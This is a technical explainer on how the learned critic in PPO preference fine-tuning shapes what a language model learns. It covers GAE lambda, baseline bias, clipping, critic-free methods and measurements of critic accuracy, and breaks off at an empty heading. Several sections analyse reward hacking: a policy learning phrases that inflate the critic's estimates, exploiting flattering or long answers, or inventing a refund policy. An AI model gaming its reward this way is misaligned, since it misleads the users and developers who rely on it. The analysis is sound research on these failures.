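# How the learned critic shapes what a language model learns in preference fine-tuning

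## What does the critic do in preference fine-tuning?

Preference fine-tuning adjusts a language model that already produces fluent text so that people, or AI systems standing in for them, rate its answers more highly. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and for some years its usual algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains the language model, called the policy, alongside a second model called the critic, or value model. The critic takes in a prompt and an unfinished answer and predicts how well the finished answer will score. It is needed only during training, when its predictions help determine which words the policy will produce more often and which less.

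### From preferences to a reward

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, introduced a method that later work largely kept. They started from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, sampled four continuations of a passage and asked a person to pick the best. They then trained a second model to predict those picks, and used PPO to train the language model to write text that the second model scored highly. 5,000 comparisons were enough to change the style of the writing so that people preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 86% of the time.

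The second model is the reward model. Most later work trains it on pairs. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed people two summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. If $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other one, the reward model $r$ learns by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

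where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability. Only the gap matters, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues shifted it so that the human-written summaries in their data averaged zero.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method from summaries to general instructions to produce InstructGPT. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations of good behaviour, then trained a reward model on rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts. Finally, they ran PPO on 31,000 prompts without human labels, using the reward model's scores in place of human ratings.

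A policy that chases the reward model's score without restraint tends to drift into text that no person would choose. The standard restraint is the KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the starting model. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how differently two models spread their probability.) Training then maximises

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

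where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues wanted this term partly to keep the text coherent and partly to hold the policy within the range of text on which the reward model's scores still mean something.

### An answer as a sequence of decisions

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes how PPO treats writing as a series of decisions. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus every token before position $t$, and the action is the next token, $y_t$, so an answer of $T$ tokens takes $T$ decisions. When the model writes a single answer, each new state is the previous state with the chosen token added, so the only randomness is in which token the policy picks.

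A reward model scores only the complete answer, and Stiennon and colleagues state that theirs gave no reward at intermediate steps. If a 300-token answer scores badly, the score alone doesn't show whether the trouble began at token 12 or token 290. Deciding which tokens deserve the credit or blame is the problem of credit assignment. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues introduced the method PPO uses for this in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), where they developed it on simulated robots learning to run and stand up.

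Their starting point is the value of a state. For an answer with one reward $R$ at the end, leaving the KL penalty aside for the moment,

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,R \mid s_t\,],$$

which is the average reward the current policy would get if it continued from this partial answer. It is easy to misread this as a grade for the text so far. It is a forecast about one particular writer: a clumsy opening can have a high value if the policy usually recovers from it, and the same opening can change in value as the policy changes.

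Anyone can estimate a value by brute force, by sampling many continuations of the partial answer and averaging their rewards. The result is a Monte Carlo value. Doing this at every token of every answer would cost far too much, and the critic is the cheap substitute. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *LE CRITIQUE*, give the simplest way to train one: at each position, penalise the squared gap between the critic's prediction and the reward that the answer finally received. A common measure of success is explained variance, which Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *VRPO*, write as

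$$1 - \frac{\text{Var}[R - V]}{\text{Var}[R]}.$$

Explained variance is the share of the variation in rewards that the critic predicts. A value of zero or less means the critic does no better than a constant. Even a perfect critic will normally score below 1, because a half-written answer could still turn out well or badly.

What the policy needs from all this is the advantage of each token, the number that says how strongly to push that token's probability up or down. Formally, it is the value after the policy commits to the token, minus the value before. With no reward until the end, and before the last token, that is

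$$A(s_t, y_t) = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The update to the policy then follows the direction

$$\sum_t \hat{A}_t \, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t),$$

where the hat marks an estimate. A positive $\hat{A}_t$ makes the token likelier in that context and a negative one makes it rarer. PPO adds a clipping rule to restrain large changes in a token's probability within one round of updates, but the clipping never reverses the sign of the push.

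### Two uses for one prediction

The critic can enter $\hat{A}_t$ in two ways, and much of the disagreement about critics turns on the difference between them.

In its more modest use, the critic provides a baseline, an expected reward that training subtracts from the actual reward to get $R - V(s_t)$. This reduces noise. For example, an answer that scores 0.6 is poor if the policy usually scores 0.9 on that prompt, but the raw score alone doesn't show this. Even a wrong baseline leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, as long as it does not depend on the token being judged.

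The more ambitious use is to let the critic's later predictions replace the observed reward. Reinforcement learning researchers call this bootstrapping. Its basic unit is the one-step residual,

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is whatever reward arrives at step $t$: zero until the last token, then $R$, with the value after the last token set to zero. (The general formula also discounts later rewards. The preference work described here mostly does not.) If the critic's predictions equalled the true values, the residual would be exactly the advantage.

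Generalized advantage estimation, or GAE, blends the two uses through a single setting, lambda, which runs from 0 to 1:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

At lambda 0, only the first residual remains, and the advantage relies on the critic's prediction one token later. At lambda 1, the intermediate predictions cancel in pairs, leaving $R - V(s_t)$, the observed reward minus a baseline. For values in between, the observed reward has weight $\lambda^{T-t}$, which shrinks quickly with distance from the end. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.95, which gives the observed reward a weight of only about 9% for the first token of a 48-token summary. The critic's later predictions make up the rest of the estimate of what that token led to. In an answer of several hundred tokens, the training signal for the early tokens comes almost entirely from the critic.

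Schulman and colleagues accepted some reliance on the critic because observed rewards are noisy, and averaging out that noise takes more samples. They also warned that an error introduced by the critic can lead training to a poor solution no matter how much data there is.

### A three-step example

Suppose a customer asks a company's assistant a question, and the assistant replies in three sentences. To keep the example simple, we treat each sentence as one step. The reward is 1 if a rater approves of the reply and 0 otherwise, so a value is the chance that the rater will approve.

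In this example, the critic's values are all exactly right. Before the assistant writes anything, half of its possible replies would win approval, so the value is 0.5. The first sentence answers the question correctly, which raises the value to 0.8. The second invents a refund policy, which lowers it to 0.2. The third closes politely without correcting the invented policy. The rater disapproves, so the reward is 0.

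| | Sentence 1 (correct) | Sentence 2 (invention) | Sentence 3 (closing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value before the sentence | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Advantage, lambda 0 | +0.3 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Advantage, lambda 1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Advantage, group average of 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

At lambda 0, the update encourages the good sentence and puts most of the blame on the invention. At lambda 1, it discourages all three sentences, including the good one, because the reply failed. The penalty on the good sentence is noise. Of all the replies that open with this sentence, 80% succeed and give it +0.5, and 20% fail and give it −0.5, so its average is +0.3. Lambda 0 gives that figure immediately, while lambda 1 reaches it only by averaging over many replies.

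Lambda 0 looks better here only because the critic is exact. Every figure in the lambda 0 row is the difference between two of the critic's predictions, except the last, which compares a prediction with the reward. At lambda 1, each figure uses one prediction, and only as a baseline.

The bottom row of the table belongs to methods that have no critic. They sample $K$ answers to the same prompt and compare their rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, subtracts the group's average and, in its original form, divides by the group's standard deviation:

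$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}.$$

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, or RLOO, leaves the answer under judgement out of the average:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

The table shows the group method without the division. Either way, every token in an answer gets the same number, so the polite closing is penalized as much as the invented policy. Only comparison across many answers can separate the two.

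### What the KL penalty adds to the critic's task

The example left out the KL penalty, and in classic preference training that omission matters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual arrangement: the reward model's score lands on the end of the answer, while the penalty spreads across the tokens. Each token therefore has a small reward of its own,

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)},$$

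and the last token receives the reward model's score on top. The value of a partial answer becomes the expected score minus all the penalties still to come. So the critic has to forecast two things at once: what the reward model will make of the finished answer, and how far the policy will stray from the starting model on the way there.

The second part can be large. The final 6.7-billion-parameter policy of Stiennon and colleagues had a KL divergence of 14 from its starting point. With $\beta$ at 0.05, that gives an average penalty of 0.7 per summary, on a scale where human-written summaries average zero. The penalty starts at zero, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, and the critic has to adjust its predictions as the penalty grows. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2023) points to another difficulty, that events late in a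 text vary widely and can still greatly change the value of an early token.

GRPO takes the penalty out of the reward and puts it directly into the training objective, so the advantage reflects the score alone. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, gives the simpler advantage calculation as a reason for the change. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many teams later dropped the penalty altogether when they moved to verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check such as whether a final answer is correct.

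### How critics came into preference training, and why many teams dropped them

In the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the policy and the critic shared one network. Stiennon and colleagues separated them a year later, because updates to the critic could damage the pretrained policy early in training. In their comparison, two networks achieved a clearly higher reward but used more memory. Separation also let them start the critic from the reward model's weights. The reward model already turns text into a score, as the critic must, but it was trained on finished answers, while the critic nearly always evaluates unfinished ones.

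Ouyang and colleagues built their critic the same way, from a GPT-3 model whose final layer they replaced with one that outputs a single number. They used a 6-billion-parameter critic for policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, so the largest policy was about thirty times the size of its critic. They considered a larger reward model, but training one with 175 billion parameters was less stable, which made it a worse starting point for a critic, and took a lot of compute.

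The first complaint about this arrangement was that it takes too much memory. Ahmadian and colleagues count up to four models in memory at once: the policy, its frozen copy, the reward model and the critic. *DeepSeekMath* notes that the critic is typically about as large as the policy, and that scoring only the last token may make it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. Ahmadian and colleagues, who worked with human preference data, also argue that a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so the noise that a critic is meant to reduce is mild, and training may as well treat the whole answer as a single action.

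The Chinese company DeepSeek was already using GRPO in its general-purpose models by the time of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), but most of the field took notice only after *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported strong mathematical reasoning from training without a critic. *DeepSeek-R1* also gave another reason to omit the critic, since a model reasoning at length often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, which makes it even harder to predict the final reward from a partial answer. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) write in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that the open-source community has largely abandoned critics since then, citing memory, simplicity and unreliable value estimates.

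The shift was broader than the evidence behind it. *DeepSeek-R1* compared the two methods on a set of mathematics problems. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at lambda 0.95, the default in most open-source code, but came close to it at lambda 1, where the critic serves only as a baseline. The harm therefore came mostly from relying heavily on the critic's predictions. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1's results, lists two teams that used PPO at lambda 1, and one of them, Logic-RL, found it clearly better than GRPO. These results all come from tasks with checkable answers. The argument about long, self-revising reasoning also applies less to a short reply to a customer, though the critic takes up just as much memory.

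Interest in critics has since revived. Wei and colleagues cite several recent critic-based methods that perform well against GRPO. One line of work uses a privileged critic, which receives information hidden from the policy, such as a reference answer or a grading rubric.

Most of this debate has been about which method reaches a given score with less memory, less computing or fewer samples. The three-sentence reply raises a different issue. The rater's disapproval gave it a single reward of 0, but its correct first sentence came out at +0.3 or −0.5 depending on how training used the critic. Over many updates, such differences could affect which habits a policy picks up, including reward exploitation, where a habit raises the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. Researchers have closely studied reward models as a source of misalignment, where a trained policy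 behaves in ways its designers and raters did not want. As early as 2020, Stiennon and colleagues tested what happens when a policy optimises a reward model too hard. Critics have hardly been studied in this way. Zhu and colleagues make a related complaint about noisy rewards, saying that the reward model has received considerable attention while the value model has been "largely overlooked" as a place to deal with the noise. In PPO both models shape every update, but it is not yet clear how much of what a policy learns, good or bad, comes from the critic.

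## When does a critic's error change what is learned?

Every critic is somewhat wrong, because it estimates the expected reward of a policy that keeps changing. Whether its errors change what the policy learns depends largely on where they enter the advantage. Errors in the prediction for the text before a token cancel out on average, but when lambda is below 1, errors in predictions for the text after it generally don't, so they affect what the policy learns.

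### Why a wrong baseline cancels out

Take a partial answer $s$, and let $b(s)$ be any number that depends on $s$ but not on the next token $y$. Subtracting $b(s)$ from the reward changes the expected update at this position by $-b(s)$ times the average of $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid s)$. That average is zero:

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid s)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid s) = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y \mid s) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid s) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

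The first step holds because the gradient of a quantity's logarithm is the quantity's gradient divided by the quantity. The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1 for any model parameters. Informally, the probabilities of all tokens can't rise together, so pushing on all of them equally has no effect.

At lambda 1 the advantage is $R - V(s_t)$, and the critic makes its prediction from the text before the token, so the expected update is the same whether the critic is accurate, useless or stuck at zero. An inaccurate critic usually adds noise to the update but does not bias it. Schulman and colleagues prove this for baselines that use any earlier state or action, and Venkatraman and colleagues extend it to outside information that is independent of the token, given the text so far. A fixed reference answer meets this condition, but the reward that this particular answer went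 on to receive does not. That reward can leak into the critic's predictions if an implementation updates the critic on a batch before computing that batch's advantages. In the extreme case that Schulman and colleagues describe, the critic has memorised the batch, so every residual is zero and the policy gets no learning signal.

The three-sentence reply to a customer illustrates this cancellation. After the correct first sentence the true value is 0.8, but suppose the critic predicts 0.4. At lambda 1, the first sentence's advantage doesn't use that prediction, so it is still $R - 0.5$, which averages +0.3. The error affects the second sentence's advantage, where 0.4 becomes the baseline. Suppose the language model invents a refund policy in the second sentence 20% of the time. The other 80% of the time it writes an accurate sentence, which leads to approval in 95% of cases.

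| Second sentence | Chance | Chance of approval | Average advantage, baseline 0.8 | Average advantage, baseline 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | 20% | 20% | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Accurate sentence | 80% | 95% | +0.15 | +0.55 |

The wrong baseline raises the invention's advantage from −0.6 to −0.2 but leaves the average update unchanged, because only the gap between the two sentences' advantages matters, and it is 0.75 in both columns. If the policy turns adjustable scores into probabilities, as language models do, the average update to the invention's score is its probability times the difference between its advantage and the mean advantage. This is $0.2 \times (-0.6 - 0) = -0.12$ with the right baseline and $0.2 \times (-0.2 - 0.4) = -0.12$ with the wrong one.

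### How bootstrapping lets the error in

At lambda 0, the same mistake changes the first sentence's advantage from +0.3 to $0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1$. Every reply that opens with this correct sentence gets the same −0.1, so collecting more replies doesn't remove the error.

Substituting a wrong critic into the formula for GAE shows what happens at other settings. Write $\hat V$ for the critic's prediction and $e(s) = \hat V(s) - V(s)$ for its error, which is zero once the answer is complete. The average advantage that a token receives is

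$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A_t \mid s_t, y_t] = A(s_t,y_t) - e(s_t) + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k \ge 1} \lambda^{k-1}\,\mathbb{E}[e(s_{t+k}) \mid s_t, y_t].$$

The term $-e(s_t)$ is a baseline error, so it cancels. The sum is the bias. It is zero when lambda is 1, because the factor in front of it is zero, and at any lambda if the critic is exact.

The formula also shows that the size of the critic's error is a poor predictor of the harm it does. If the critic underrates what follows by the same amount whichever token the policy picks, the sum is the same for every token and acts as another baseline. The 0.4 misleads the policy only if the critic underrates the correct opening by more than it underrates the alternatives. A small error that consistently favours one kind of sentence can therefore do more harm than a large error that affects all kinds equally.

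Even a uniform error affects what is learned, because the sum stops when the answer ends. If the critic's predictions are too low by the same amount at every position, the error penalizes tokens that continue the answer but not a token that ends it, so training favours short answers.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, report a similar failure. They trained a model on competition mathematics with an automatic checker, using a lambda of 0.95 and a critic that started from a reward model. The reward model scored text lower the further it was from complete. Soon after training began, the model's answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The checker was unlikely to prefer short answers, so Yuan and colleagues blame the advantages, which were most inflated for the earliest tokens. But inflation shared by every candidate token would cancel.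 The formula suggests, more specifically, that answers shortened because tokens that made an answer look closer to finished led to text the critic rated more highly. On either account, the critic led the policy to shorten its answers, which the reward did not favour.

Yuan and colleagues also write that using an arbitrary value function adds no further bias to the policy gradient. Their derivation correctly removes the baseline term, but the remaining multi-step returns still contain the critic's predictions. The claim therefore holds at lambda 1 or for an exact critic, but it is misleading as a general assurance about the policy lambda of 0.95 that they suggest.

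### How much of the signal comes from the critic

For a token with 200 more to come, a lambda of 0.95 gives the final reward a weight of only $0.95^{200} \approx 0.000035$.

| Tokens still to come | Weight at lambda 0.95 | Weight at lambda 0.99 | Weight at lambda 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 200 | 0.000035 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 2,000 | practically 0 | 0.000000002 | 1 |

The critic's predictions for the nearest tokens count most toward a token's credit. When λ in generalized advantage estimation (GAE) is 0.95, about 64% of the weight falls within the next 20 tokens and 95% within the next 60. An early token in a long answer therefore gets credit if the critic's predictions rise over the next few sentences, almost regardless of how the answer ends. Rewards still affect this credit indirectly, because the critic learned from earlier ones, but that influence is only as good as the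 critic's learning.

The default lambda of 0.95 came from robot simulations and video games, where it made more sense. In the walking tasks of Schulman and colleagues, a reward arrived at every time step, so even a short stretch of experience contained observed rewards. They got their best results for two-legged walking with lambda between 0.96 and 0.99, and found that setting lambda to 0 introduced too much bias. When an answer gets only a single score at the end, training with the same setting depends far more on the critic.

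Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, tested this dependence on 1,460 mathematics problems that their 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve. A sound training method should solve nearly all of them, so a failure points to the method. They used DPPO, a variant of PPO that limits the absolute change in a token's probability. Training was stable at lambda 1 but unstable at 0.99, where the critic predicted values outside the possible range of 0 to 1. Confining its predictions to that range made training at 0.99 stable too. This suggests that the instability came from the critic's errors, which the lower lambda let affect training, and not from the lower lambda alone. With further repairs to the critic, training fitted the problems faster at 0.99 than at 1, so some bias can be worth accepting. Several recent methods raise lambda as answers get longer.

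### Do value estimates resist reward hacking?

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, draw the much stronger conclusion from the cancellation result that value modelling is resistant to reward hacking (another name for reward exploitation) and tolerates an imperfect critic. They argue that value estimates "function as baseline and don't change the optimized objective in expectation". By contrast, they consider process reward models, which score each intermediate step of an answer, highly susceptible to reward hacking. Their method, GenAC, uses a critic that writes out its reasoning before it predicts a value.

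If a process reward model overrates restating the question, and training adds up the scores of the steps, a policy can raise its total by restating the question repeatedly. A critic used at lambda 1 does not create this incentive. Schulman and colleagues show that GAE amounts to adding the change in the critic's prediction to each step's reward. Over a whole answer these changes cancel, apart from the prediction at the start. Text that raises the prediction without improving the outcome gains credit at first, but loses it when the prediction falls or is compared with the actual reward.

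When lambda is below 1, a phrase that raises the critic's prediction keeps some of the credit even if the prediction later falls back. Suppose a confident phrase raises the prediction by 0.3, and the prediction falls back 100 tokens later. At lambda 0.95, only 0.6% of that fall counts against the phrase. The policy can then learn to write phrases that raise the critic's predictions, whether or not they raise the reward. Shan and colleagues avoided this problem by using lambda 1 in their own runs, but their argument doesn't apply to the many PPO setups that use 0.95.

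At lambda 1, the critic adds no new target for the policy to exploit, but the policy can still exploit errors in the reward model. If the reward model overrates long or flattering answers, an unbiased gradient leads the policy towards such answers, and a better critic may get it there in fewer steps. The experiments with GenAC don't show whether a better critic has this effect, because they used mathematics problems with automatically checked answers and measured accuracy without testing for reward exploitation.

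The proof also assumes that the answers come from the policy being updated and that every answer contributes fully to the update. Neither holds in ordinary PPO. Shan and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers at a time and used them in minibatches of 256, so after the first minibatch, the remaining answers came from a slightly older policy. They also used clipping at 0.2 and rescaled advantages within each batch.

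PPO allows for this by multiplying each token's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Before clipping, this preserves the cancellation, because the old probabilities divide out:

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid s)\,\frac{\pi(y \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid s)}\,b(s)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid s) = 0.$$

Some newer methods leave the ratio out, which makes the baseline part of the training objective. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, prove that lowering the baseline by a constant then also trains the policy to imitate the older policy's answers, with a strength proportional to the constant. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reaches the same result by another route. A critic whose estimates are too low would have this effect by accident, and one whose estimates are too high would push the policy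 away from those answers. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that nothing limits how far such a push can move a policy from a failed answer, and that without safeguards the policy's behaviour eventually degenerates.

Cao and colleagues also ask when training that reaches the best policy will stay there. For the updates they study, one way to ensure this is to weight each whole answer by the product of its token ratios, but the noise in that product typically grows exponentially with the answer's length. The alternative is to combine a KL penalty with a baseline that, at the best policy, equals the best achievable value after the penalty. With any other baseline, training no longer stays at the best policy. The theorem does not cover PPO, which uses a separate ratio for each token.

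Clipping stops the critic's errors from cancelling out in PPO itself. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) explains that clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability past a set ratio to its old value when the advantage is positive, and to lower it past a set ratio when the advantage is negative. Clipping has no effect while the old and new policies are identical. Once they differ, the sign of the advantage, which depends partly on the critic, determines which tokens drop out of the update.

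For example, suppose that two tokens were equally likely under the old policy, and that the current policy gives them 65% and 35%. Both lead to a reward of 0.5, so the correct advantage is zero for each. If the critic predicts 0.4, both get an advantage of +0.1. Clipping at 0.2 removes the first token's gradient, because its probability ratio of 1.3 is above the limit of 1.2, and the update raises only the second token. If the critic predicts 0.6, both get an advantage of −0.1. Clipping then removes the second token's gradient, because its ratio of 0.7 is below the limit of 0.8, and the update lowers only the first token. Both errors move the policy back towards 50–50, so they don't average out as noise would. The effect is fairly benign in this case, since it keeps the policy closer to the old one.

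It is harder to say how much clipping matters in full-scale training. On the same 1,460 problems, Qi and colleagues found that ordinary PPO collapsed even at lambda 1, while DPPO, which uses a different clipping rule, did not. Lambda 1 therefore doesn't guarantee stability, but the comparison doesn't show how much the critic's errors contributed to the collapse. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes a related dispute about models that improved at mathematics after training on random rewards. Some researchers attribute the improvement to a bias in clipping. Others attribute it to test problems that the models may have memorised or to flaws in the evaluation, and some found no consistent improvement.

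### Why an unbiased baseline can still change where training ends

The baseline's effect cancels on average over unlimited samples from one fixed policy. In practice, training updates the policy after a limited number of samples, and the updated policy generates the next ones. Chance results in early samples can therefore change which answers the policy tries later, and the baseline affects how much those results change the policy.

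Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this in *Beyond variance reduction* with a problem small enough to analyse completely. A policy repeatedly chooses one of three options, which always pay 1, 0.7 and 0. At the start it picks the best option only about 0.6% of the time, the middle one 12% and the worst one 88%. They computed the baseline that makes the updates least noisy, then compared it with baselines half a point higher and half a point lower. The higher and lower baselines make the updates equally noisy, and the updates are unbiased with all three.

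Some of the 15 runs with the lower baseline settled permanently on the 0.7 option, as did some runs with the least noisy baseline. Every run with the higher baseline or the true value reached the best option, though convergence could be slow. Chung and colleagues also proved that in this problem, learning with the least noisy baseline can settle permanently on the wrong option, while learning with a noisier baseline reaches the best one with probability 1.

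The sign of the advantage explains this. If the baseline is below 0.7, choosing the middle option gives a positive advantage, so the policy chooses it more often, which strengthens it again. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. If the baseline is between 0.7 and 1, the middle option's advantage is negative, and every update favours the best option, whichever one the policy picked. They also ran a simpler test with two options, with rewards of 1 and 0, and set the baseline at −1, so both options had a positive advantage. They did 100 runs at each of three step sizes, and the policy got stuck on the zero-reward option in 5% of runs at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

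At lambda 1, the direction of a critic's error therefore matters as well as its size. A critic whose values are too low makes the policy commit early to whatever it happens to try, while one whose values are too high keeps it trying alternatives. The refund example shows the risk of choosing a baseline only for low noise. The least noisy baseline for the second sentence is 0.35, far below the true value of 0.8. It would give an invention that a rater happened to approve an advantage of +0.65 instead of +0.2. Failed inventions correct this on average, but an early streak of approvals could make inventing common before they do.

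Chung and colleagues found the same pattern in a task with many steps, a grid of four rooms with the best reward in the farthest one. Policies trained with lower baselines lost their variety sooner and tended to get stuck, and the policy with the lowest baseline ended up reaching no reward at all. Policies trained with higher baselines earned more, although they didn't fully converge on the best route either.

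A follow-up, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), proves that training with the true value as the baseline reaches the best policy with probability 1, in a setting where training without a baseline can permanently fail to reach it. The noise in the updates is unbounded in both cases, so noise reduction can't explain the difference. The baseline instead makes the updates less aggressive, which keeps the best option's probability from shrinking to zero. The critic's accuracy can therefore matter even at lambda 1, because the guarantee is for the true value and a learned critic only approximates it.

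These results come from tiny problems, and mostly from natural policy gradient, which in these problems divides each update by the probability of the chosen option. Rare choices therefore cause very large changes in the policy, which PPO's clipping is meant to limit. Chung and colleagues prove that with the ordinary policy gradient, the policy eventually learns the right option in the two-option problem, but they also found that with a negative baseline it could stay near the wrong option for a very long time. Shan and colleagues trained for 200 steps, and in that time a policy that would eventually recover may look much the same as one that never would.

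## How well do critics track value within a response?

A policy that learns from limited samples depends on the quality of its critic, even at lambda 1. Researchers can measure that quality directly because a language model can resume from any point in an answer. They cut an answer off partway, make a Monte Carlo estimate of the partial answer's value by sampling many continuations, and compare the estimate with the critic's prediction for the same text. The continuations have to come from the policy whose results the critic predicts.

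The Monte Carlo value is also an estimate. If the true chance of success is $p$, the average outcome of $K$ continuations has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$, which is at most 0.031 for 256 continuations and 0.044 for 128. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error about 1.4 times as large, so small changes in value are hard to confirm.

When a test covers many problems, a critic can come close to the right values just by distinguishing hard problems from easy ones. For credit assignment, its predictions also have to rise and fall in the right places within a single answer. Experiments on this have used tasks with automatically checked answers, mostly mathematics. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so the value of a partial answer is the chance that the policy will finish it correctly.

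### Replacing the critic with sampled continuations

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025; first posted 2024) tested PPO's critic at every reasoning step, using 256 continuations per step. They searched extensively for good PPO settings, which led them to set lambda to 1, and then trained models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on school and competition mathematics.

For the larger model on competition problems, the share of the critic's predictions within 0.05 of the Monte Carlo value started low and rose to 65%. The critic often gave high values to partial answers that almost never led to a correct solution, and low values to promising ones. Its errors also grew towards the end of an answer. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic relies on memory for early steps, which resemble its training data, and generalises poorly to later steps, which are more varied.

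They also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, the critic did barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Yet its explained variance, measured here against the Monte Carlo values, was high, at 0.7 to 0.9. Both results are possible because most steps leave the chance of success unchanged, so a critic can misjudge the few that change it and still be roughly right nearly everywhere.

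The paper's alternative, also called VinePPO, drops the critic and samples continuations during training. By default it samples nine from the start of each reasoning step and nine from the end. Every token in the step gets the same advantage, which is the average reward from the end minus the average reward from the start. This is the advantage at lambda 0, with sampled averages replacing the critic's predictions. Sampling errors average out to zero, so they add noise but no bias.

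One example gives $f(x)=2x-3$ and $g(f(x))=5-4x$ and asks for $g(4)$. The model should have looked for the $x$ that makes $f(x)$ equal 4, but it set out to calculate $f(4)$. VinePPO gave that step an advantage of −0.6. The later steps, which carried out the mistaken plan, got 0 because the model already had no chance of reaching the correct answer.

VinePPO achieved higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO with both models and on both sets of problems. On the competition problems, each training step took 380 seconds for the smaller model and 583 for the larger, compared with 80 and 312 for PPO. But VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in a ninth as many steps and about a third of the total time for the smaller model, and in about a third as many steps and about two thirds of the time for the larger. It also didn't need the memory used by PPO's critic, which was 112 GB for the larger model.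 These answers had at most 1,024 tokens, and sampling would take much more computation for long reasoning.

VinePPO's estimates from nine continuations fall within 0.05 of the reference 70–90% of the time, but this figure overstates their precision. Averages of nine pass-or-fail results come in steps of 0.11, so an estimate can never fall within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5. The close estimates must come mainly from partial answers that are almost certain to pass or almost certain to fail.

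Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute the improvement to better credit assignment, reasoning that the two methods differ only in how they estimate values. But the switch also changed the form of the advantage. PPO at lambda 1 used the observed reward minus a baseline, so each token's advantage included the randomness of everything that came after it. VinePPO's one-step differences exclude most of that randomness, which even an exact critic would not have removed at lambda 1. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the benefit of accurate step-level advantages, but the improvement is probably larger than a better critic alone would give PPO at that setting.

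### Good at separating answers, flat inside them

*Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether PPO's critic improves on the group average that GRPO uses. The researchers froze the policy, trained only the critic, and compared its predictions with Monte Carlo values for about 5,000 partial answers to 1,000 mathematics problems. The group average, taken over 40 answers to the same problem, differed from the Monte Carlo values by 0.164 on average. With lambda set to 1, the critic was off by 0.161 on answers it had not trained on and by 0.152 on answers it had. Its predictions were nearly identical to the group average.

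In further tests that included science, general-knowledge and programming questions, averaging just two continuations was more accurate than the critic in every field. But the reference values came from only 20 continuations, so part of each error is noise in the reference. This noise makes the methods look closer in accuracy than they are.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, call this pattern value flattening. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open 4-billion-parameter model, on mathematics with lambda 1 and no KL penalty. They then estimated the value at 19 points in each of 64 answers, using 128 to 256 continuations per point. These Monte Carlo estimates often changed sharply from one point to the next, but the critic's predictions hardly moved and sometimes moved the wrong way. During training, the critic got better at telling correct answers from incorrect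 ones, but its predictions varied less within each answer.

### Why training favours flat predictions

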